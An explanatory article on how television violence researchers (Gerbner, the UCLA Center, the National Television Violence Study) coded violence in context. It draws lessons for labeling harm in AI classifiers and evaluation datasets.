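# Annotating violence and harm in context: what television content analysis offers AI harm classifiers and evaluation datasets

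## What it means to annotate violence in context

Content analysis is a research method in which trained people watch or read media and record what they find as data, following fixed written rules. Since the 1960s, researchers have used it to study how much violence appears on television, who commits it and how programmes present it. Companies that build AI systems now do closely related work when they have people label text, images and video as harmful or harmless, then use the labels to train and test models that screen content. To annotate violence in context is to record both the violent act and the circumstances that give it meaning, such as the motive, the injury, and whether the story treats it as a joke.

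### How content analysis works

For the *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997), a large American survey, researchers randomly selected programmes shown between six in the morning and eleven at night on 23 channels over 20 weeks. The sample contained 2,693 programmes, or about 2,500 hours.

Researchers then write the coding scheme, which consists of definitions, categories and rules. In doing so, they have to settle cases on which reasonable people disagree. The UCLA Center for Communication Policy, which monitored American television in the mid-1990s, described a cartoon character who is hit on the head with a two-by-four, to a funny sound effect, and carries on happily. Some people think this is the worst kind of violence because nobody gets hurt and a child might copy it. Others grew up on such cartoons and see no harm in them. Researchers have to decide whether to count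 the blow as violence, and every total the study reports depends on that choice.

Coders (called "annotators" in AI work) apply the scheme, and they need to know which stretch of content receives one set of codes. This stretch is the unit of analysis, and it can be a single act, a scene or a whole programme. Deciding where one unit ends and the next begins is called unitizing, and it happens before coders assign any categories. Suppose that in one scene a robber punches a guard, a second guard shoots the robber, and the robber's partner shoots the second guard. A coder who works by scene counts one unit, while a coder who starts a new unit whenever the attacker or the target changes counts three. Both methods are valid, but their totals are not comparable. The choice of unit also limits what a coder can record, because a weapon belongs to one act, but punishment may not come until the end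 of the film.

In the last step, two or more coders separately code the same material, and the researchers measure their agreement, either as a plain percentage or with a coefficient that allows for chance. Where coders often differ, the data reflect the coders as much as the programmes. Good agreement does not prove that the scheme is good, because coders can apply a poor definition consistently.

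### Where human labels enter AI systems

A harm classifier is a model that assigns content to categories of harm. OpenAI offers one to developers, and its reference page, *Moderations*, lists thirteen categories with a yes or no for each. The category "violence" covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and "violence/graphic" covers content that depicts these in graphic detail. Both categories apply to images as well as text.

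Such a system usually relies on human labels in both training and testing. During training, annotators label examples and developers adjust the model until its output matches the labels. During testing, developers run the model on an evaluation dataset, a fixed set of examples whose human labels serve as the answer key. *HarmVideoBench* (2026), for example, pairs 1,379 videos with 4,137 multiple-choice questions and tests 19 models on them.

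Some newer systems use no task-specific training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives a general-purpose model a platform's community guidelines and label definitions, and asks it to judge a post. Human judgement still shapes both the wording of the policy and the labels used to test the model. With or without such training, a test built on annotators' labels cannot detect that a model has missed a distinction the annotators never recorded.

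### Two films, one label

Hwang's master's thesis, *Violence on American Television* (2001), compares two films. *The Terminator*, in which a killer cyborg hunts a young woman, glamorises aggression as a way to solve problems. *Schindler's List*, about the Nazi murder of Jews in occupied Poland, shows the moral, social and psychological devastation that violence causes. Viewers are very unlikely to confuse the two, though Hwang offers the comparison as an illustration, not a coded result.

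The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) sets age ratings for films in the United Kingdom and adds a few words of warning. Its warning for *Schindler's List* is "strong violence, threat, language". Its warning for *The Terminator* is "strong language, violence, sex", and the note beneath calls the violence moderate, although at one point the cyborg punches through a man's chest. Anyone who sorted films by these descriptions would therefore rank the violence in *Schindler's List*, which presents killing as a tragedy, as more severe than the violence in *The Terminator*, which presents it as entertainment. The warning for *The Expendables*, a 2010 action film with Sylvester Stallone, is "strong violence and language", nearly the same as the one for *Schindler's List*.

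In fairness to the BBFC, its longer notes on *Schindler's List* do mention the Holocaust and the persecution of Jews. A yes-or-no category has no longer notes. All three films depict death, so all three meet OpenAI's definition of "violence", which leaves at least these questions open:

- Who commits the act? It may be a hero the audience admires, a villain, a policeman or a child.
- To whom? An armed attacker is a different target from a prisoner.
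- Why? People in films kill in self-defence, for revenge, for money, on orders and for pleasure.
- With what result? The victim may suffer, die or get up unhurt, and the story may reward the attacker or punish him.
- In what tone? A film can play the same shooting as a joke, a thrill or a loss.

Context features are the recorded answers to questions about the violence in a programme. Such questions date back at least to the late 1960s, when, according to the UCLA Center, a federal task force wanted to know who killed whom and with which weapons, whether the violence was justified, and whether programmes showed its consequences in full.

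Recording one feature of the context is rarely enough. In both of Hwang's films a villain kills people who have done him no harm, so a coder who noted only the attacker and the target could easily code the killings alike. The films differ in result and tone. *Schindler's List* stays with the terrified and the bereaved, while *The Terminator* moves on to the next chase. Result and tone also require the most judgment from a coder. Anyone can point to a gun or a wound on the screen, which makes it manifest content, but glorification is latent content that the coder has to infer from the music, the camera work and the way other characters react.

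Context can decide a film's age rating without appearing in its content warning. The BBFC's entry for *The Expendables* records that the film company removed one shot, in which a hero sadistically twists a knife into a guard's neck, to obtain a "15" certificate instead of an "18". The entry describes who acts, against whom and in what spirit, but the warning on the film includes none of these details.

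### What content shows and what a rule allows

A descriptive label records what the content shows, such as "a man in uniform shoots an unarmed prisoner." A policy label records whether a given rule allows that content, with outcomes such as "remove" or "not before ten in the evening." Many later disputes come from collecting descriptive labels and using them as policy labels. OpenAI's "violence" category is descriptive, and OpenAI advises developers to review the results before they show a model's output to a user. A developer who blocks everything labeled "yes" has adopted a policy against all depictions of violence, probably without meaning to.

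NBC broadcast *Schindler's List* on Sunday 23 February 1997. *U.S. lawmaker*, a report by the news agency JTA, says that Tom Coburn, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, objected to the nudity, killing and swearing and called the broadcast an "all-time low" for the networks. The UCLA Center called the film a textbook case of how context can make graphic violence appropriate, and noted that Coburn apologised within days. Neither side disputed what the film showed, but they disagreed about what a network should broadcast on a Sunday to homes with children.

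Online platforms write this kind of distinction into their rules. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit, TikTok and others into content rules (what is visible), context rules (the setting in which a reviewer judges it) and justification rules (its purpose). One example is a ban on content that depicts, advocates or mocks sexual violence, with an exception for content that raises awareness of it or condemns it. Some of the paper's cases can't be decided without a missing fact, such as whether the audience is children or the purpose is medical, so an annotator can describe the image accurately and still have no grounds for a policy label.

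Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, build the separation into their dataset. They first have models record facts about each image, which for violence include weapons, real or fictional gore, combat sport and news footage. Only then do they apply a rule. In their notation,

$$z_{c,p}(x) = f_{c,p}(A_c(x))$$

in which $x$ stands for an image, $c$ for a category of risk and $p$ for a policy. The recorded facts are $A_c(x)$, the policy's rule for that category is $f_{c,p}$, and the decision to block or pass is $z$. If the rule changes, the decision can change while the facts stay put. Of the 265 images in their test set, 262 appear with both outcomes. That proportion says little about ordinary uploads, since the researchers went looking for images near the boundaries of policies. What the design does give is an audit trail: anyone who disputes a decision can see whether the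 quarrel is with the facts or with the rule.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found problems with having people report the facts and a formula turn them into a verdict. The researchers invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features. For each rule, they took 2,000 images or snippets of text and had 20 people judge every item in each of two conditions. One group never saw the rule and only reported which features were present, and the researchers counted any reported feature as a violation. The other group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it.

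The feature reports produced more violations than the direct judgements in all four settings, although logically the two procedures should match. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the first group what the judgement was for did not close the gap. AI models trained on the feature reports also wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgements, and the average loss of accuracy was about the same as when the researchers corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels. The researchers suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

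None of the four rules concerned violence, and all the participants came from one online marketplace for small tasks, so the size of the gap may differ for violence or for other annotators. The researchers also deliberately left out features that depend on a person's intent. Motive is central to violence in context, and there is no reason to expect people to judge it more consistently than they judge the length of a skirt. It is safer to ask annotators both what is there and whether it breaks the rule, and to keep the answers in separate columns.

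### Why governments and broadcasters paid for the coding

In June 1968, after a run of political assassinations, President Lyndon Johnson convened a national commission on violence, and its media task force hired the communication scholar George Gerbner to analyse television drama. Senator John Pastore then argued that television violence might be a public health risk, and Congress put $1 million into research. The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee, whose members included staff of NBC and CBS, delivered its report on 31 December 1971. It found a tentative indication that viewing violence made some children more aggressive. In 1972, the Surgeon General told the Senate that this was enough to justify action.

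In the 1990s the broadcasters paid for monitoring, by the UCLA Center's own account out of fear of legislation. After a season of murder-themed television films in May 1993, Senator Paul Simon told the industry to arrange independent monitoring or expect Congress to step in. The broadcast and cable networks agreed in 1994. The four broadcast networks financed the UCLA project, and the cable industry financed the National Television Violence Study. Congress still passed a law in 1996 requiring new television sets to contain the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their label. This started a dispute over what the label should contain. The industry wanted age ratings, in effect a policy label. Parents' groups wanted descriptions of the content so that they could apply their own rules, and the industry replied that few parents would use anything so complicated. Most networks gave in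 during 1997 and added letters for violence, sex and language to the age rating, but the V for violence did not indicate who was involved, why the violence happened or what resulted from it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether people or machines can do better than that letter. Content surveys show how often violence appears on television and in what circumstances, and agreement tests show which of those circumstances coders can record consistently. Experiments test whether a feature of the context changes how viewers react, and other studies record what viewers themselves count as violent. The labels that rating bodies, platforms and AI datasets use today show how much of this research is used in practice. The newest evidence comes from tests of AI models that must judge a violent scene by its context.

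## Counting violence and judging it: the Cultural Indicators and UCLA projects

George Gerbner's work for the federal media task force grew into Cultural Indicators, a yearly survey of television drama that he ran at the University of Pennsylvania. His team applied one fixed definition of violence to every programme and combined the results into a single number that Congress and the press could follow from year to year. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the UCLA Center for Communication Policy thought that counts made big headlines but did not fully address the problem. They instead judged whether the violence in each programme raised concern in the context of the story.

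### What Gerbner's coders recorded

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Violence Profile No. 11*, define violence as "the overt expression of physical force" that hurts or kills someone, or that makes someone act against their will for fear of injury or death. The definition covers force used with or without a weapon, against oneself or others.

Hard cases needed further rules. A threat counts only if it is credible, so a robber who holds a knife to a clerk's throat commits violence, while a man who shouts that he could murder his brother-in-law usually does not. Insults never count. The target must be a person or something like a person, so harm to a talking rabbit counts but harm to a deer in a hunting scene does not. Accidents and natural disasters count when they hurt someone. The team reasoned that writers decide who gets hurt in a fictional accident, and that it is worth knowing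 which kinds of character they choose. Comic and fantastic violence counts on the same terms as serious violence, and coders note the tone of each incident separately.

Coders work with three units: the programme, the violent episode and the character. A programme is one complete story, so a half-hour show of three cartoons counts as three programmes. A violent episode is a scene of violence among the same participants, so two men trading thirty punches count as one episode, and a new one begins if a policeman joins the fight. For each major character, coders record sex, age, race, social class, whether the character is "good" or "bad", and whether he or she commits or suffers violence.

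The team sampled one week of network drama a year, usually in the autumn. The sample covered the evening hours from eight to eleven (from seven on Sundays) and weekend mornings, when the networks showed children's programmes. By 1979 the archive held 1,674 programmes. To check whether one week could represent a year, the team compared its early samples with 365 programmes, one for each day of a year, and found no significant difference in the mix of networks, formats, types and tones.

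### The Violence Index

Gerbner's team added five of its measures together to make the Violence Index:

$$VI = \%P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + \%V + \%K$$

- %P is the percentage of programmes that contain any violence.
- R/P is the average number of violent episodes per programme, with non-violent programmes included in the average.
- R/H is the number of violent episodes per hour.
- %V is the percentage of major characters who commit violence, suffer it or both.
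- %K is the percentage of major characters who kill, die by violence or both.

The team doubled the two rates because they are small numbers, usually between 4 and 9, and would hardly register beside the percentages.

Suppose that in an invented season, 80 per cent of programmes contain violence, with 5 violent episodes per programme and 6 per hour. Sixty per cent of major characters are involved in violence and 10 per cent in killing. The Index is 80 + (2 × 5) + (2 × 6) + 60 + 10 = 172, close to the real score of 174 for 1979. The Index has no unit, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score for another year, network or time slot.

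Suppose new writers play every one of those acts as slapstick, including the deaths. The Index stays at 172 because the formula does not include tone. The same five episodes count, and a man killed by a falling piano is still a victim. If the writers also let everyone who would have died survive, %K drops to zero, but the Index falls only ten points, to 162.

Something similar happened in the real data. In 1979, for the third year running, no major character in the weekend children's programmes killed anyone or died by violence. The programmes still scored 210, against 153 for prime time. Nearly 92 per cent of them contained violence, and they averaged 17.2 violent episodes an hour, three times the evening rate.

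The Index depends more on how widely violence is spread than on the number of violent acts, although people think of it as a count. In the invented season, the two rates supply only 22 of the 172 points. Writers who halved the number of fights, but kept at least one in each violent programme and the same characters in them, would lower the score by 11 points. Gerbner and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it made the Index "not easily altered or manipulated by superficial script changes".

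CBS used a cruder score for its own shows that was easier to satisfy. In *Violence on Television*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast from around 1976, James McAdams, producer of the police drama *Kojak*, described a point system that gave each show a yearly total of violent incidents. *Kojak* had cut its violence by 36 per cent in a year. McAdams seemed more worried about how shows portrayed the aftermath. He disliked gun battles after which the characters appear a moment later in a completely different mood, whereas the people he had talked to about real shootings stayed haunted for life. A producer could meet the network's target without showing how the remaining gun battles affected the characters.

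The one-week sample is adequate for scoring the whole schedule but less reliable for parts of it. Between 1967 and 1979 the overall Index stayed between 166 and 204. It peaked in 1976, and Minnesota Public Radio (1977) reported a record score when Gerbner appeared before a congressional subcommittee the following March. But NBC's early-evening score rose from 72 in 1978 to 198 in 1979. NBC showed seven dramas in that slot in each sample week, and the number containing violence rose from two to five, which is weak evidence of a change in policy.

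### Who hurts and who suffers

Gerbner cared less about whether viewers copied television violence than about what it taught them about power. The UCLA Center for Communication Policy quotes him as saying in 1994 that television contributed relatively little to actual violence, "maybe 5%", and much more to people's fear of violence. If the concern is what viewers learn from violence, it matters which characters can hurt others and which suffer.

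The team measured this with risk ratios. For each social group, it counted the major characters who commit violence and the ones who suffer it, then divided the larger number by the smaller. A character who does both counts toward both numbers. The ratio is positive if the group has more perpetrators and negative if it has more victims. If 20 old women in a sample commit violence and 50 suffer it, the ratio for old women is −2.5.

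In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1979, the ratio was −1.07 for men and −1.25 for women. The gaps were much wider in some smaller groups. Older women had six victims for every perpetrator, and for every ten boys who committed violence, 14 suffered it. Only "bad" men, "bad" women and, by a slight margin, older men were more likely to hurt others than to get hurt. A similar ratio compares killers with characters who die by violence, and among men killers outnumbered the dead by about two to one.

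Some of these figures probably rest on few characters, since only about a quarter of older women were involved in violence. The killing ratio for women swung from four deaths per killer in the earliest years to four killers per death in 1975, which seems more likely to result from small numbers than from a change in scriptwriting. The ratios also don't show who hurts whom, so a ratio of −6 for older women could reflect attacks by young men, husbands or other old women. A character who slaps one person also counts the same as a character who wounds ten.

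Even so, few later harm schemes allow this kind of calculation, because few record the age, sex, race or class of the people involved. Without those codes, researchers who found that violence had become rarer couldn't tell whether the remaining victims were mostly women.

### The broadcasters' objections

The networks were still rejecting the whole approach in October 1981, when Heard (1981), in *‘Perennial’ TV Violence Issue Argued*, reported on a House subcommittee hearing. Gerbner testified that weekend children's programmes now averaged more than 25 violent acts an hour, up from 17 the year before. His own figure for 1978 was 25.0, so the rate had returned to roughly its level of two years earlier. He and his colleagues had already noticed that violence in children's programmes tended to rise one year and fall the next.

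Gene Mater, a senior vice-president of CBS, disputed both the figures and the method. CBS ran its own study, which defined violence as "the use of physical force against persons or animals", whether performed or threatened, and left out comedy. If a truck runs over Bugs Bunny and he bounces back up, Mater said, "we don't consider that violence". The study found that violence had fallen by a third since its peak in 1974–75. Gerbner's overall Index had barely moved over much the same period, from 175 in 1973–74 to 174 in 1979. Both sides could have counted correctly and still reached these results.

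Gerbner replied that it was not an indexer's job to excuse some violence as funny, and that "humorous messages are as effective as serious messages". A year earlier, he and his colleagues had written more cautiously of evidence that comic and fantasy violence conveys some lessons of violence, citing laboratory experiments in which children watched aggressive films or cartoons. Those experiments concern imitation, whereas Gerbner's theory was about viewers learning who is powerful and who is vulnerable. The experiments do not show that viewers learn this as readily from a cartoon as from a police drama.

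The dispute over whether to count accidents and natural disasters comes from the same difference in purpose. Viewers can't imitate an earthquake, so a network accused of inspiring crime could fairly object that counting earthquakes inflates the total. But a researcher studying which characters writers treat as expendable would lose data by leaving them out. Gerbner and colleagues called such an exclusion "analytically unacceptable". They conceded that striking out against injustice differs from committing it, but argued that such exceptions hardly affect the overall pattern of power.

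The coders recorded tone, and the team published separate scores for comic programmes alongside the total, so a reader who thought slapstick harmless could look at the serious programmes alone. These scores could have satisfied both sides, at least on comedy, but the networks and newspapers argued about the headline figure, which did not take tone into account.

Critics also complained that the Index added together different kinds of quantity (a percentage of programmes, a rate per hour and a percentage of characters) and that doubling two of its components seemed arbitrary. The team responded with statistical tests. A factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind several measures, found a single factor behind all five components in prime time. Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 when the parts of a score rise and fall together, was .89. Doubling the rates raised the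 raw version of the coefficient from .75 to .80.

This reply is only partly convincing. Some of the agreement comes from the arithmetic, since the two rates share a numerator and a programme without violence lowers both rates as well as %P. In children's programmes alpha was only .66, and the percentage of characters involved in killing fell as the hourly rate of violence rose. The Index was therefore least consistent internally for the cartoons that the two sides argued about most. Even a perfect alpha would show only that the five measures move together, not that a higher total is worse for anyone.

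### How the UCLA project judged context

A film can still draw objections after a network cuts violence from it. CBS made more than 30 cuts to *Death Wish* before broadcasting it. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, four CBS affiliates still refused to show the film because of the violence that remained and because the story seemed to endorse vigilante justice.

The UCLA project, which Jeffrey Cole directed, dealt with objections of this second kind. It covered three television seasons, from 1994–95 to 1996–97, and published a report on each. The networks funded the project, but their contract with the university gave them no influence over the findings and no access to a report before its release.

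The UCLA Center for Communication Policy defined violence even more broadly than Gerbner did. It included any act, attempt or physical threat of force and any consequence of force, in sport and slapstick as well as drama. Like Gerbner, it held that there are no accidents in fiction, although it treated walking into a wall as less serious than punching somebody. The researchers could use such a broad definition because a scene that met it only qualified for discussion, whereas in a count it would have raised the total.

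In the 1996–97 season, the staff examined at least four randomly chosen episodes of every entertainment series the four main networks showed in prime time or on Saturday mornings. They also watched every television film, mini-series, cinema film and special in those hours. For comparison, they sampled two weeks each of eight cable channels, public television and three independent Los Angeles stations, and added 40 popular rental videos and five video games. They excluded news under the networks' agreement with Senator Simon.

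Student monitors watched the tapes and filled in a sheet for each violent scene, which for some films meant more than 50 sheets. Once a week the whole group met, often for over four hours, to watch the scenes and argue about them. A programme could go down as a problem only if Cole agreed. The group worked from fourteen questions:

| Question | What increases concern |
|---|---|
| When is the programme on? | An early slot, when more children watch |
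| Does it carry an advisory? | No warning to viewers |
| Is the violence integral to the story? | The story would lose nothing without it |
| Do characters consider alternatives? | They turn to violence by reflex |
| Is the violence provoked? | A character starts it or looks for a fight |
| How much of the programme is violent? | There is little else in it |
| How long are the scenes? | They run on to fill time |
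| How graphic is it? | The gore adds nothing to the story |
| Is it glorified? | Music, effects or other characters make it exciting or admirable |
| Who commits it? | A hero uses it casually |
| How realistic is it? | A realistic programme makes violence look less serious than it is |
| What are the consequences? | Nobody suffers, or the violence pays |
| Is it a hook? | Promotions or commercial breaks use it to hold viewers |
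| What are the weapons? | Excessive force, or household objects that a child could copy |

No single question was decisive, and none had a fixed weight. The Center did adopt some standing policies. For instance, punishment must normally come within the same episode, because viewers may miss the next one. The Center refused to require punishment immediately after the act, pointing out that Sherlock Holmes would then have to unmask the murderer within moments of the crime.

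Several of the questions concern the broadcast rather than the scene. The Center thought that *Nash Bridges*, a CBS police series, would have raised more than occasional concerns if it had aired earlier in the evening, so the same episode could get a different verdict at eight o'clock than at ten. "Raises concerns" is therefore a policy label, which the group reached using descriptive answers on the scene sheets.

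The film *Ghost*, which CBS broadcast in the third season, shows how the UCLA Center judged violence in context. The villain has arranged the hero's murder and later threatens his widow. At the end of a fight with the hero's ghost, he falls onto a window sill and a large shard of glass impales him. The Center accepted that the audience wants the villain to "get it good" and that the plot calls for his punishment, but it still found the shot excessive, so the film raised concerns. A discreet cut just before the impalement might have changed the Center's verdict, whereas Gerbner's coders would have recorded an episode and a death either way. A year earlier, the Center had praised ABC for an edit of *The Last of the Mohicans* that limited the violence without harming the story.

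The opposite happens with comedies. An episode of the sitcom *Home Improvement* might contain several scenes of "violence" under the Center's definition, none of which would worry anyone. Such slapstick would raise Gerbner's Index if someone got hurt.

### What the UCLA reports found

The second report was fairly encouraging. Olson (1996), in *UCLA report on TV violence captures networks' attention*, writes that fewer series raised frequent concerns in 1995–96 than in the season before. The Center also saw improvement in the cinema films the networks showed and in their promotions. The remaining problems included frequent violence on UPN, a new network, and what the report called "sinister combat violence" in several of the most popular children's shows.

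Specials built around real footage of animals attacking and sometimes killing people had also become a problem. Gerbner's survey would have missed them because he sampled only drama. Monitors who watch all the entertainment on a network, with a broad definition and no formula they need to preserve, are better able to notice something they had not expected.

In the third season, the Center objected to throat-slashings and decapitations in several cinema films, and said gore for its own sake was a frequent problem. It also had frequent concerns about NBC's *Dark Skies*, which were more serious because the show aired at eight o'clock.

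### What each method gives up

The main advantage of Gerbner's work is that his team applied the same basic definition for thirteen years, so a flat trend suggests that whatever the definition measured did not change. A fall in the number of series that worried the UCLA group could mean that programmes had improved or that the group had grown used to them. Outside events could also change the standards. When the industry introduced programme labels in the middle of the 1996–97 season, the UCLA Center for Communication Policy admitted that it could no longer compare the use of advisories with earlier years.

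The UCLA judgements would also be hard for anyone else to repeat. The Center described its questions as part of a formula but gave them no weights, so the result depends on who is judging. Two groups could fill in identical scene sheets for *Ghost* and still disagree about the shard of glass. In the procedure the Center describes, one monitor watches a tape and one meeting reaches a verdict, so there is no independent second verdict to compare it with. Gerbner had two pairs of coders record every programme separately, so their disagreement could be measured.

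But the Index doesn't help a parent choose a programme or show a producer what to fix. Gerbner's team did not even calculate it for individual programmes. A UCLA judgement includes reasons, and these can lead to remedies such as trimming the shot or moving the show to ten o'clock. The UCLA method is plainly better for questions like whether *Schindler's List* belongs on television, since the Index would count a great deal of violence but not record why it is there.

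The UCLA questions also have a gap. They cover who commits the violence, and whether that person is a hero or resembles the viewer, but not who the victim is. A season in which nearly all the victims were old women could pass without comment if each death served its plot, whereas Gerbner's risk ratios would show the pattern.

The UCLA method is also slow, and its researchers admitted that at times they "longed for the ease of counting". But much of what they wanted to know can be recorded without a meeting. Coders can use fixed categories to record whether an attacker was provoked, whether the victim shows pain and whether the violence is punished in the story, without deciding whether any of it is acceptable. Researchers can then count the answers. The cable industry's study, from the same years, took this approach.

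## The National Television Violence Study: recording context at three levels

In the National Television Violence Study, coders recorded the circumstances of each violent act, and the researchers decided later which combinations gave cause for concern. Teams at four American universities carried out the study between 1994 and 1998. *UCSB Researchers Help Change the Way Television Violence is Viewed*, a newsletter article from the Department of Communication at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that the cable industry's trade association gave $3.3 million for the study and that the Santa Barbara researchers found defining violence the hardest part.

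The researchers reviewed earlier experiments on viewers to choose which circumstances to record. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* names three harms they had in mind: viewers may learn to be aggressive, grow indifferent to real violence, or become unrealistically afraid of it.

### What counts as violence

The study defines violence as the open use of physical force, or a credible threat of it, "intended to physically harm an animate being or group of beings". This excludes insults, whose harm is not physical, and earthquakes, which nobody intends. It includes a hunter shooting a deer, which Gerbner's coders would not have counted.

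Hwang, whose thesis reanalyses the third year's data, describes three forms that violence can take:

- In a credible threat, the perpetrator clearly means to harm the target and has the means ready, but does not follow through at once.
- A behavioural act is any action meant to harm the target, whether or not it succeeds, so a shot that misses counts.
- Harmful consequences are injuries whose cause the programme does not show, as when a detective finds a stabbed body.

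Accidents count as violence only when they happen during intended violence. King, Bridgman and colleagues (2003), in *Television Violence in New Zealand*, give the example of someone who means to hurt another person and hurts himself instead. Talk about violence does not count, though a companion study of non-fiction programmes did include it, and spoken descriptions made up a quarter of its violent episodes.

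Threats count as violence even though nobody has yet used force, and they made up 28 per cent of the interactions that Hwang analysed. Behavioural acts made up about 67 per cent, and consequences and accidents roughly 2 per cent each.

### Three units and their codes

The smallest unit is the violent interaction, in which one perpetrator performs one type of act against one target. A new interaction begins when any of the three changes. The researchers made the unit this small because weapons and injuries can change from moment to moment in a fight. A violent scene is a series of related violent acts without a significant break in the actual or imminent violence, and it can contain many interactions. The largest unit is the whole programme, which coders judged after watching it to the end.

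A perpetrator or target can also be a group, such as an army. Coders enter "mixed" if its members differ in sex or race, and "can't tell" if the programme gives too little information.

The full scheme had 27 measures. These are the main ones:

| Unit | Feature | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Type of perpetrator and target | Human; animal; supernatural creature; human-like animal; human-like supernatural creature |
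| Interaction | Sex, age and ethnicity of both | Fixed categories for each |
| Interaction | Orientation towards others | Good; bad; good and bad; neutral |
| Interaction | Law status | Works for the state as an official, police officer or soldier; does not |
| Interaction | Reason | Protection of life; retaliation; anger; personal gain; mental instability; other |
| Interaction | Justification | Justified; unjustified |
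| Interaction | Means | Body; unconventional weapon; conventional weapon other than a firearm; handheld firearm; heavy weapon; bomb |
| Interaction | Extent (behavioural acts only) | One; some (2–9); many (10–20); extreme (over 20) |
| Interaction | Pain, depicted harm and likely harm | None; mild; moderate; extreme, for each |
| Scene | Rewards | Self-praise; praise from others; money or goods |
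| Scene | Punishments | Self-condemnation; condemnation by others; non-violent action such as arrest; violence by a third party to stop the attacker |
| Scene | Graphicness (blood, gore, dismemberment) | None; mild; moderate; extreme |
| Scene | Humour | Present; absent |
| Programme | Anti-violence theme | Present; absent |
| Programme | Consequences | None; short-term only; long-term |
| Programme | Realism | Actual reality; re-creation of reality; fiction; fantasy |
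| Programme | Style | Live action; animation; both |

Coders mark an act as justified if the plot presents it as morally right in the circumstances, even if they disagree. A pacifist, for example, should still enter "justified" when a hero shoots a kidnapper. The UCLA group, by contrast, had to make its own moral judgement.

Pain and harm have separate codes because a film can show one without the other. Pain means visible or audible suffering, such as a scream or a hand clutching a wound. Harm means injury or incapacity. For example, a man knocked unconscious without making a sound shows harm but no pain.

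Likely harm is the injury that the same act would do to an average-sized person in real life. The researchers subtracted it from the depicted harm:

$$\text{gap} = \text{depicted harm} - \text{likely harm}$$

If the four levels run from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme), a cartoon character who is hit on the head with a two-by-four and carries on happily might score 0 − 3 = −3. A negative gap means the programme understates the injury.

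Coders also look for rewards and punishments in the next scene, because these may come only after the violence ends, as when a town thanks its hero. They consider the whole story when coding the anti-violence theme. A programme qualifies if it presents alternatives to violence, has main characters repeatedly discuss the bad consequences of violence, emphasises pain and suffering, or consistently punishes violence more than it rewards it. Edward Donnerstein, one of the researchers, told the UCSB Department of Communication that they classified the film *South Central* as anti-violence despite its many violent acts, because it showed them in an educational context.

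### One robbery, three interactions

In an invented police film, a robber points a gun at a shopkeeper and demands the money in the till. The shopkeeper refuses, and the robber punches him in the face. An off-duty police officer, the hero of the film, shoots the robber, who falls, gets up with no visible wound and raises his hands. The officer says, "I think they're closed," and nobody shows any pain.

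The violence continues without a break, so this is one scene. The threat and the punch involve the same two people, but they are separate interactions because the type of act changes. The shot has a new perpetrator and a new target, so it is a third interaction. Gerbner's coders would have counted two episodes, with the second beginning when the officer joined in.

| Feature | Threat | Punch | Shot |
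|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator and target | Robber, shopkeeper | Robber, shopkeeper | Officer, robber |
| Type of act | Credible threat | Behavioural act | Behavioural act |
| Perpetrator's orientation | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Perpetrator's law status | No | No | Yes |
| Reason | Personal gain | Personal gain | Protection of life |
| Justified | No | No | Yes |
| Means | Handheld firearm | Body | Handheld firearm |
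| Extent | Not coded | One | One |
| Pain | No force used | None | None |
| Depicted harm | No force used | None | Mild |
| Likely harm | No force used | Moderate | Extreme |

Some of these entries are debatable; for instance, a coder could attribute the punch to anger. The officer has law status even off duty because the category depends on employment. The gap between depicted and likely harm is −2 for both the punch and the shot.

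Coders then give the scene as a whole one set of codes. Humour is present because of the officer's remark, and graphicness is "none". Rewards are absent, unless somebody thanks the officer in the next scene. Punishment is present because a third party used violence to stop the robber. Coders assign the programme codes only after watching the whole film. If the shopkeeper is later too frightened to reopen, they record long-term consequences, although the robbery itself shows none.

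The study records a character's orientation (good or bad) for each interaction, but it records humour for each scene. To find out whether good characters' violence is funnier than bad characters', Hwang copied the scene's humour code to every interaction in the scene, which she calls "bringing down" the code. All three interactions in the robbery then count as humorous, although only the shot involves a joke. Hwang therefore reports the share of perpetrators who commit violence "in a humorous context", which includes perpetrators who never make a joke.

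Copying down the punishment code produces a stranger result. Nobody reproaches the officer for shooting the robber, but the shot counts as violence in a scene with punishment because it was itself the punishment.

### What the third year found

For the study's third year, the researchers sampled 3,212 programmes on 23 channels between October 1996 and June 1997. They combined these into a composite week, a single week's schedule drawn from many different weeks, so that unusual events would be less likely to distort the results. A New Zealand study from 1991 took place at the start of the Gulf War, and King and colleagues think war news almost certainly explains the high rate of violence recorded.

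Under the contract with the cable association, the researchers left out religious programmes, game shows, infomercials, instructional programmes, sport and breaking news. That removed 462 programmes and left 2,750 to code. Sixty-one per cent of programmes contained violence.

The figure had hardly changed since the study began. Kunkel (2007), one of the study's leaders, told the US Senate in *The Effects of Television Violence on Children* that it was 60 per cent for the roughly 10,000 programmes of all three years. He added that the measures of the amount and nature of violence varied by no more than a point or two from year to year. When the first results came out, his colleague Barbara Wilson had predicted that any changes by the industry might not come until the third year, but none came then either.

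Hwang's tables give the third-year context figures separately for "bad" and "good" perpetrators. The percentages below are shares of each group's violent interactions, with bad perpetrators first. The punishment row is 100 minus her figures for scenes with punishment.

| | All programmes | Children's programmes | Prime time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim shows no pain | 48 / 49 | 59 / 57 | 39 / 44 |
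| Harm is unrealistically low | 34 / 32 | 57 / 51 | 22 / 25 |
| Scene contains no punishment | 61 / 59 | 64 / 63 | 58 / 56 |
| Scene contains humour | 41 / 43 | 63 / 63 | 29 / 34 |
| Scene shows blood or gore | 19 / 18 | 2 / 2 | 37 / 36 |

Children's programmes show almost no blood and the least pain, and more than half of their violence does unrealistically little damage. Screening for gore alone would miss nearly all of this violence.

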